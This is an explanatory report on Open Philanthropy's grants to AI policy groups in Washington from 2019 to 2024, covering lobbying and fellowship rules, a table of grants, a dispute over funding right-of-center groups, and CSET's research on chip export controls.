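# Open Philanthropy and AI policy organizations in Washington, 2019 to 2024

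## Open Philanthropy and the kinds of organization that work on policy in Washington

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that advises Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on how to give away most of their fortune. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Between 2019 and 2024, Open Philanthropy funded much of the research, staff fellowships and advocacy in Washington that dealt with catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

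Open Philanthropy finds, investigates and recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given more than $4 billion by then, and linked the new name to a plan to also advise other donors, who had supplied over $100 million in 2024. This report uses the name "Open Philanthropy" because the organization went by that name from 2019 to 2024.

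### From effective altruism to AI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good. Many of the funders and staff in this report belong to it, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists it among the causes that Moskovitz and Tuna have financed. Its best-known early recommendations were health charities with measurable results, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Many effective altruists connect that work to AI through longtermism, the view that the effect of our actions on the far future is a leading moral priority.

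Longtermists argue that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, and that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than have ever lived. They conclude that the harm from an event that wiped out humanity, or left it permanently worse off, would go far beyond the deaths it caused at the time, so even a small cut in its probability could be worth a great deal of money. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate those probabilities, or that multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number is a sound guide to spending. People can share this concern without being longtermists if they think AI could cause a disaster within a few decades, because it would harm people already born.

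Open Philanthropy chose causes by three tests, which Coefficient Giving still uses: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts), and tractability (how far additional money would help). By its own account, the organization began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when the field was small. It also argues that the market will supply too little safety work, because frontier companies collect the rewards of more capable AI quickly while much of the risk falls on other people. When Open Philanthropy advertised its first technology policy fellowship in 2021, it said one reason was its belief that US government policy would shape the course and effects of AI and biotechnology.

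Grants for AI policy are hard to judge because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a think tank prevented, whereas a funder working on lead poisoning can measure lead in people's blood. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for such goals, and relies instead on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison between grants. In AI policy, the intermediate goals that an outsider can see include published research, people in government jobs and changes to bills, but whether they lower the risk of catastrophe is still debated.

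### Four kinds of organization

The groups that received this money, and similar groups that did not, go by four overlapping labels: research institute, fellowship program, 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4). The first two describe an organization's work, while the last two refer to paragraphs of the federal tax code that set out what it may do with its money.

A research institute, or think tank, employs analysts who publish reports, brief officials and testify before Congress. Some are part of a university, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is at Georgetown, and others are independent nonprofits, such as the RAND Corporation. A fellowship program recruits candidates, trains them and helps them find a host office, which is a congressional office, agency or think tank. The fellow works there while another organization pays the salary. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants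 offered placements of six or twelve months, with a possible second term, and did not require prior policy experience. Older programs, such as that of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had worked in much the same way for years.

Most institutes and fellowship programs are 501(c)(3) charities, or belong to one. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, and in return the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office and may lobby only within limits. The default limit, that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does, is vague. Most public charities can instead choose a fixed scale, which allows them to spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 spent on their mission and smaller percentages of spending beyond that, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. On that scale, a charity with a $2 million budget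 may spend $250,000 on lobbying, and one with a $50 million budget may spend $1 million, or 2 percent of its budget.

A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may do any amount of lobbying that serves its stated purpose. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Gifts to it are not tax-deductible.

Lobbying has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Direct lobbying means asking legislators or their staff to support, oppose or change particular legislation. Suppose a senator has introduced a bill that would require companies to get a government license to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. An analyst who meets another senator's aide and asks for that senator's support is lobbying. If the same analyst publishes a study that fairly sets out the evidence on how licensing has worked for drugs and aircraft, and sends it to every office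 on Capitol Hill, that is not lobbying, even if the study concludes that licensing is a good idea. Advice to the White House or an agency about an executive order or a regulation is not lobbying for purposes of these limits either, because neither is legislation. A charity can therefore influence policy a good deal without using any of its lobbying allowance.

Tax rules also make it easier for a foundation to fund research and training than advocacy, whatever the foundation thinks of advocacy. A private foundation such as Good Ventures pays a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying or earmarks for it, although it may give general support to a public charity that lobbies a little. An individual willing to forgo the tax deduction can give to a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit.

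### Fiscal sponsorship and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

A new project often has staff and a donor before it legally exists. In that case a registered charity can act as its fiscal sponsor. The sponsor houses the project, receives its grants, runs its payroll and accounts, and usually keeps a percentage as a fee. In the fullest form of sponsorship, the project's staff are legally the sponsor's employees. The sponsor answers to the tax authorities for how the project spends the money, and the project's lobbying counts toward the sponsor's limit. Grants to sponsored projects can be hard to trace, because they may appear in public records under the sponsor's name and the project files no tax return of its own. New projects can also start under other arrangements. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the founders of the Horizon Institute for Public Service,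 which now runs the technology policy fellowship, started it as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had a legal entity that could pay fellows directly.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, allows federal agencies to borrow staff from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States*, the law treats a person on loan from a nonprofit like one on loan from a state government, and the home employer may go on paying the person's salary, with or without repayment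 from the agency. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, an agency can provide all, part or none of the funding. Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the borrowed employee regardless of who pays. The regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), add that the agency must certify the nonprofit and that all parties must sign a written agreement. They also require the person to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home employer, so a program cannot hire someone new and immediately lend them to an agency.

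The system receives little oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules, did not know how often agencies used them. Politicians have noticed the potential for outside influence. According to *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study of the Act, Senator Chuck Grassley began a "sweeping review" in early 2023 after Politico reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was funding jobs in the Biden administration.

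### Does the Act cover Capitol Hill?

Politico's October 2023 article on Open Philanthropy, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, is the best-known account of the Horizon fellowship. It stated that the IPA lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. This is correct for fellows in the federal government, provided the nonprofit and the fellow meet the conditions above, but the claim about Capitol Hill does not match the text of the Act.

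The Act authorizes assignments to a "Federal agency," a term that includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or the offices of their members. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the agencies listed, and the list in the regulations contains no such addition.

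Fellows in Congress depend instead on each chamber's ethics rules. Both chambers ban "unofficial office accounts", meaning private support for official work. On its face, the ban covers an outsider paying a legislative aide, but fellowships are an exception. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a House office may accept a fellow whose sponsor pays the salary if the program mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The office must not assign the fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, a scientist at a pharmaceutical company may join the Science Committee's staff for a year on her company salary, provided she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

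The Senate's rule is similar but in one respect firmer. The Senate Ethics Committee's guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, also requires an educational purpose, and it bars a fellow with an outside funder from working on issues related to the funder's interests. If a fellow stays more than four weeks, the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end.

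The House had no equivalent when Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, submitted testimony to a House committee. It kept no records on fellows at all, he wrote in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. The Senate's records were incomplete. His organization examined 2,014 Senate forms filed between 1988 and 2016, and about 16 percent of the supervisors' reports did not name the source of the fellow's pay. An outsider could therefore check only some of the Senate's fellows, and could check House fellows only if a sponsor chose to publish their names.

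Outside salaries are not unusual for congressional fellows. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programs for geologists, veterans and specialists in aging. But it is unclear how the rules apply to a philanthropic sponsor. The House's example concerns a drug company, whose interest in a bill is easy to identify. A foundation that wants the government to take AI risk seriously has no product to sell, and neither chamber's guidance spells out whether such a policy goal is an "interest" that a fellow must stay away from. Much of the later dispute over Horizon depends on how that question is answered.

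### When the organizations began

Most of the groups are young. The main exception is RAND, which dates from 1948 and was an established adviser to the government long before Open Philanthropy existed.

| Year | Organization | What it is | Open Philanthropy money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Research institute at Georgetown University | Yes |
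| 2022 | Technology policy fellowship | Fellowship program, first advertised in 2021 | Yes |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Charity that took over the fellowship | Yes |
| 2023 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Research institute | Yes |
| 2023 | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Yes |
| 2023 | Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | No |

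The Center for AI Policy, in the last row, was funded by donors other than Open Philanthropy. It is easy to mistake for a grantee because it shared Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophic risk and asked Congress for some of the strictest rules proposed in this circle. Its donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grantmaking process funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The center says Open Philanthropy turned it down for funding in 2025.

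## How the grants were made and where the money went

An Open Philanthropy grant usually began with a phone call of about an hour. Open Philanthropy had no standard application form and rarely asked for a formal proposal. A staff member, the grant investigator, talked with the potential recipient about its plans, budget and likely problems, and the two worked out a proposal together. The process typically took one to three months and required two to ten hours of the recipient's time. It could take a week if the investigator already knew the organization well, and nine months or more if the project was large or complicated.

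Luke Muehlhauser, who led the work on AI governance, was usually the investigator for AI policy grants. Open Philanthropy credits him as investigator or recommender on at least $112 million of the grants in the table below.

An investigator who found the case for a grant strong wrote it up for senior leadership, discussed it with them and usually had an answer within two weeks. Approval at this stage was called "conditional approval." Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an older account of the process, also describes a much shorter procedure, with some basic checks for risk to the organization, that program officers could use for up to 10 percent of their grantmaking.

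After conditionally approving a grant, Open Philanthropy sent a formal recommendation to an outside funder, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The funder ran its own legal checks and made the final decision. Funders could legally refuse, but they paid more than 99.5 percent of over 3,500 recommendations, and most of the rest fell through because the recipient asked to cancel. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

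In 2023 the median wait between conditional approval and payment was 25 days for an American nonprofit and 52 days for a university. Grants that involved lobbying could take a few months. After payment, the investigator checked in about every six months, by phone or with a short form, and for most grants these check-ins replaced formal reports. This suited small organizations, but it left outsiders with few documents for judging what a grant achieved.

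### The stated strategy

Between the 2020 election and Joe Biden's inauguration, Muehlhauser explained the thinking behind these grants in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. His example of success was a task force on nuclear proliferation that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged, and the senators introduced a bill to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

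Muehlhauser was much less sure what the equivalent would be for AI. He wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI," software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but he found it hard to say which nearer goals would help. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might make catastrophe less likely, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might raise economic growth and so make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty," meaning that a funder does not know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

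Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm, called sign uncertainty, can make an attractive grant look poor. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing almost nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If we change his example so that the grant has a 40 percent chance of doing nothing and a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the chance of success stays the same. But the expected benefit falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

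Much of the money therefore went to learning which goals were worth pursuing and to finding and training people who might later pursue them. Muehlhauser also funded research and advocacy for a few goals that already looked good, such as better ways of checking that an advanced AI system is safe. He also funded training and advice for governments, for which he named CSET and the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington. He had no fixed list of approved goals because his team's views were still changing, and he did not require grantees to be interested in transformative AI.

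In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons for CSET's first grant. It expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved. It thought the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so it wanted officials to have good advisers. It also thought that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority. A country can lead the world in AI and still suffer a serious accident or set off an arms race that leaves everyone less safe.

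Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts. It said that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice, and that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too soon, which Open Philanthropy thought could be harmful. Much of the case for funding CSET depended on its founding director, Jason Matheny, who had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy said it would need to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House and then went to RAND. Open Philanthropy continued to fund CSET and gave large sums to RAND.

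The worry about early regulation had faded by late 2024, and Open Philanthropy's AI governance team believed that frontier AI companies needed substantial regulation. The team still spent almost no time advocating particular policies and left that to its grantees, who often disagreed with one another.

### General support, project grants and discretionary gifts

CSET's two grants in 2021 were general support, which an organization can spend on anything within its mission. ARI's $3 million was also general support, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation — General Support*.

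Project grants paid for particular activities, such as the Wilson Center's seminars on AI policy and, later, its training program aimed mainly at congressional staff. According to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*, the seminars could also "help identify and empower influential experts" in Washington's AI debates, which was a key part of the grantmaking strategy.

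RAND had the most freedom, because Open Philanthropy called its payments gifts and let Matheny, by then RAND's president, decide how to spend them. He divided the October 2023 gift, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy explained an earlier gift by saying how much Matheny's past work had impressed it. The gifts relied on his judgment, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the work. Matheny chose the projects, but Open Philanthropy had known his interests for years before it gave him the money.

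The 2022 technology policy fellowship does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Open Philanthropy recommended separate grants to individual fellows and to some of their host organizations, and its published total for the fellowship also includes the cost of running the program.

### The grants

The table below lists the main grants for AI policy work in Washington. Most entries come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Two come from Longterm Wiki, a site that tracks these grants, one of them from its page *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*. The figures for the Horizon Institute come from two databases of tax filings, Granted AI and Grantable (*Horizon Institute for Public Service*). The year for ARI is when Impala, a similar database, records the payment. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a defense think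 tank.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2020 | Wilson Center | $496,540 | AI policy seminars | Good Ventures |
| October 2020 | CNAS | $24,350 | Planning | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | CNAS | $116,744 | AI and security projects | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
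| April 2021 | Wilson Center | $291,214 | Pilot of AI training program | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
| September 2021 | CNAS | $101,187 | Working group on military AI | Longterm Wiki |
| January 2022 | Technology policy fellowship | $2,869,940 | 2022 fellows in AI and biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2022 | Wilson Center | $2,011,251 | AI training program, over two years | Good Ventures |
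| March 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | $597,717 | International AI governance research | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2022 | CNAS | $5,149,398 | AI governance, over three years | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute | $100,000 | Purpose unclear | Grantable |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | General support | Granted AI |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Gift: training program, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
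| May 2023 | RAND | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity | Politico |
| June 2023 | Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 | AI safety policy research and advocacy | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Gift: four initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $2,916,898 | Salaries and operations | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | IAPS | $828,049 | Salaries and operations | Open Philanthropy |
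| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Gift: training program, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | RAND | $5,000,000 | Gift: emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | Foundation for American Innovation | $423,500 | Exit grant | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | ARI | $3,000,000 | General support, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2022 | CNAS | $8,324,325 | AI governance, over three years | Good Ventures |
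| After July 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Gift: Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| Date unclear | Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 | General support, over two years | Open Philanthropy |

CSET received $101.92 million, or 65 percent, of about $156.7 million in grants. That total excludes RAND's biosecurity money and the last three rows of the table, whose dates are uncertain. Including those rows raises the total to $174.0 million and lowers CSET's share to 59 percent. Also adding the biosecurity money raises the total to $184.0 million and lowers the share to 55 percent.

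CSET received 99 percent of the grant money in the table up to August 2021, and the table lists no later grant to it. Of the $53.9 million in AI policy grants that can be dated between September 2021 and the end of 2024, RAND received $23.5 million, and the fellowship and the Horizon Institute together received about $14.8 million. These are award dates, and CSET was still spending its money while the newer groups were getting started.

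CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had agreed to increase its funding by $42 million, but Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million for CSET's third grant. These are almost certainly the same award, since an article on CSET's website calls the $42 million its third round of funding. The $8 million January grant does not explain the difference, because adding it would bring the total to $46.92 million.

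A later revision might explain the $3.08 million difference, though neither organization says so. Listed amounts do change. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $4,816,710 for a grant that Good Ventures lists at $5,149,398 after an update in April 2024. The two also differ on the 2022 Wilson Center grant, for which Open Philanthropy lists slightly more. The difference hardly matters for CSET, because its three grants total $101.92 million with the lower figure and $105 million with the higher one, and both totals fit CSET's statement that its funding had passed $100 million.

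RAND's gifts have since become smaller. In May 2025 it received $2.5 million for the same four uses as its $10.5 million gift of October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. CNAS, however, received a renewal 62 percent larger than its 2022 grant. Muehlhauser still heads AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki also lists a managing director there for "Short Timelines Special Projects." "Short timelines" is the field's term for the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years.

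### What the public record misses

The table is a minimum because Open Philanthropy does not publish every grant. *Our process for publishing grant pages* states that it publishes almost all of them but may withhold one to protect the recipient's safety or privacy, or because opponents on a contentious political issue could use the information. AI policy became contentious enough for the last reason to apply, but there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy withheld any AI policy grants because of it. Since 2023, it has also left out the names of most individuals who receive grants.

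Contracts are even harder to trace, because Open Philanthropy publishes only some of those that serve the same purpose as a grant. Horizon's founders, for example, began as consultants. When Politico asked how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows beyond the first $3 million or so, Levine declined to say and called the number "in flux."

Anyone who searched only the tax filings of the Good Ventures foundation would miss ARI's 2024 grant, which came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate body that supports advocacy groups. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists ARI alongside housing campaigns such as California YIMBY. The same search might miss much other funding. Good Ventures says it funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, while Granted AI puts the foundation's giving that year at $320.9 million. Timing may explain part of the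 $254 million gap, but its size suggests that much of the money went out through other bodies.

According to Grantable, Horizon received $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts but the managing charity is listed as the giver. The donors behind these two gifts may have followed Open Philanthropy's advice or may have no connection with it. The recorded purpose of the larger gift is only "health."

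By late 2024 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 philanthropists besides Moskovitz and Tuna on catastrophic risks, and it said it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the previous year. A list of Good Ventures grants therefore understates Open Philanthropy's influence, but counting every gift from those donors would overstate it, since they make their own decisions and turn down most of its recommendations.

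### The dispute over right-of-center groups

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including farmed invertebrate and wild animal welfare. It said it wanted to focus on a manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Some effective altruists thought politics also influenced the decision.

The argument continued in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund US policy work even slightly to the right of center, and blamed Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation. Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support, so Habryka was not a neutral observer. One participant answered, "This is false," without giving evidence. Habryka replied that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy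 had told him it was very hesitant about anything that looked right-wing.

Others in the thread offered as counterexamples Open Philanthropy's support for the Niskanen Center, which has libertarian roots, for its work on immigration, and its 2021 support for a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union, which organizes the conference CPAC. These grants disprove the claim if it covers all policy work at all times, but neither concerned AI, and the second came well before the changes of 2024.

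The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology think tank, is a better test. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation — AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a grant of $552,500 in June 2023, so Good Ventures' money went to at least one right-of-center group working on AI. The group's next grant came in July 2024, and Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* describes it as $423,500 of operational support to close out the relationship. The timing fits Habryka's account, but funders leave grantees for many reasons, and the grant page does not give one.

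Open Philanthropy's AI governance team later conceded part of Habryka's claim. Good Ventures had told the team that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. The team said it regularly recommended such groups to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, and had found only a few strong proposals in years of searching. It added that many Good Ventures grantees, including Horizon fellows, worked with Republicans.

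Critics doubted that other donors could fill the gap. They also argued that people who expect the largest funder to refuse them may never start an organization, so the funder's own limits might partly explain the shortage of proposals.

The team conceded that the donors' wishes kept Good Ventures' money away from some right-of-center AI advocacy. The number of good projects that went unfunded as a result is still unknown. The payment rate of over 99.5 percent does not help to estimate it, because the rate covers only formal recommendations, and staff have little reason to recommend a grant they know the donor will reject.

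In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider funding a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not expect this to change much in practice, because by then it was working with more donors who could fund such groups.

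## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown

CSET, the largest recipient of Open Philanthropy's AI policy money, began in 2019 with two people. By August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports, according to CSET.

### The case for a new center

Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, a concern that echoed *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. It also worried about accidents and about what it called emergent effects, which no country intends but which result from how several countries behave, such as a crisis in which each side is tempted to strike first because it might lose its weapons if it waits.

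This helps explain why the center focused on security. The officials Open Philanthropy most wanted to reach worked in defense, intelligence and foreign policy, and they were more likely to listen to people with similar backgrounds. Jason Matheny had such a background. Besides running the intelligence community's research agency, he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, which supports research on growing animal products from cells. Open Philanthropy believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money, and that he combined this with government experience "to a unique degree."

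Most of the founding team had backgrounds in national security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science at the CIA's open-source intelligence unit, Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing.

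Friedman reported in *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* that Georgetown placed the center in its Walsh School of Foreign Service, where it could use the university's contacts in security policy. The center was legally part of the university from the first day, so it needed no fiscal sponsor. It also had access to cheap student labor. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked on its reports by the time of the 2021 grant, according to The Hoya, the student newspaper. Matheny limited the center to AI for its first two years because demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than the supply.

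Open Philanthropy called the first grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts that many grants will achieve little as long as a few achieve a great deal. It hoped that CSET would be cautious enough to avoid bringing on regulation too soon. Another risk was that Matheny might leave, and in 2021 he did, to go to the White House. Dewey Murdick, the center's first director of data science, replaced him, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support that August. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant "was basically a risk" and that the second showed the model worked.

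### From Chinese contracts to Capitol Hill

CSET takes some of its research questions from policymakers and finds others itself. Its staff then look for data that other analysts have not used, often in Chinese. For example, the People's Liberation Army publishes many of its tenders and contracts, and CSET built a dataset from them. In 2025 its researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to identify the army's suppliers, and found newer commercial companies alongside the traditional state-owned ones. The Wall Street Journal got the report as an exclusive. CSET then held a conference on the report, with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, as the main speaker. CSET (2026) adds that the report informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

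Translation supports much of this work. CSET had translated 510 documents by the end of 2023, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and Russia's national AI strategy (CSET 2023). Each translation comes with a synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology. CSET had published only 192 of them. It also takes requests from outside the center, so some of the 318 unpublished translations may have gone to officials. For large batches, the data team uses machine translation, which is instant but rougher.

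CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a project on the cybersecurity workforce that uses more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles. The center also runs free online tools, including a map of scientific research, a guide to the chip supply chain and an archive of AI laws and standards.

Officials receive the results as reports, private briefings, testimony and written comments on proposed rules. CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but about half were interviews with journalists or quotations in the press. The rest were more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies. Its count of more than 100 "data-rich analyses" includes more than 50 blog posts and commentaries. These numbers show that CSET was busy and that officials wanted to hear from it, but they don't measure whether its work changed anyone's decisions.

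CSET's *Funding Policy* states that the center does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, although its publications may include researchers' views on what would improve security. Its researchers often recommend policies. In February 2023, for example, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and recommended ways to track such investment. CSET later noted that President Biden's order on outbound investment "reflected some of the same policies." Recommending a policy in a report does not necessarily count as lobbying under the law.

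### Semiconductors and the October 2022 export controls

CSET's best-known work is on computer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few factories can make. Those factories need extremely precise machines, and the leading suppliers are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSET's researchers mapped this supply chain and looked for points where the United States and its allies could hold China back. Saif Khan, a research fellow, did much of this work. His CSET page lists a study of how China was building its own chip factories with machines imported from the three countries. If those countries stopped selling the machines, China would find it much harder to make advanced chips at home.

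CSET staff had argued for controls for more than two years before the government acted.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2020 | Carrick Flynn of CSET publishes a brief calling for tighter semiconductor export controls |
| September 2020 | Matheny recommends multilateral controls on chip-making machines to the House Budget Committee |
| March 2021 | Khan recommends export controls to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
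| April 2021 | Khan joins the staff of the National Security Council |
| May 2022 | Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf of CSET propose a new multilateral system of export controls |
| October 7, 2022 | The Commerce Department announces its controls on China |

The October rules restricted China's access to certain advanced chips, the means of building supercomputers, and the machines for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that American citizens and green card holders could no longer support certain work in China without permission, and that companies had to suspend some activities there immediately.

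Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists were "key players" in this decision. The article relied on the publications and careers in the table above and on the wording of the rules, which justified the controls partly by China's use of supercomputers to design weapons. It concluded more cautiously that longtermists had at least approved of the policy enthusiastically, if they had not produced it. The same author's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (Jacobin, 2024) dropped this qualification and argued that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET.

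Khan's career is the best evidence of CSET's influence. He published the research and then worked on semiconductor policy at the National Security Council, according to his biography at the Institute for Progress (IFP). He was there for about 18 months before the controls came out, so his earlier work very likely affected the advice he gave. But no public document shows what he recommended or how much it mattered. The White House may also have hired him because it already wanted controls and needed someone who understood the supply chain, in which case CSET supplied expertise for a decision that others had made.

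The content of the rules is mixed evidence of CSET's influence. The controls on machines match what CSET had recommended, and CSET says its work informed thinking about those machines "across multiple administrations." It makes no such claim about the controls on chips. CSET says that the Biden administration moved to control chips, and that CSET then turned to a loophole, China's ability to rent the same chips through cloud computing.

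The United States also imposed the October rules alone, whereas Matheny had asked for multilateral controls. According to CSET, Weinstein and Wolf hoped their proposed system would "reduce pressure on the U.S. to impose unilateral controls." The October rules were close to the kind of controls they had hoped to make unnecessary, although Wolf later praised the rules.

The aims also differed. The commission Matheny sat on had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Ambrose's article identifies Sullivan as an architect of the controls.

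Jacobin also pointed to Wolf's February 2023 testimony to Congress that the Commerce Department had chosen its legal basis to avoid asking for public comments before publishing the rules. Jacobin took this as a sign of inside knowledge, but Wolf had run export controls at the department from 2010 to 2017 and could have worked it out from the text. The lack of a comment period also means that there is no public file from before the decision showing whose arguments the officials considered.

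Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for the controls, presented them to a Washington audience three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He joined CSET's advisory board in October 2025, which suggests he thinks well of the center but is poor evidence of who advised him three years earlier.

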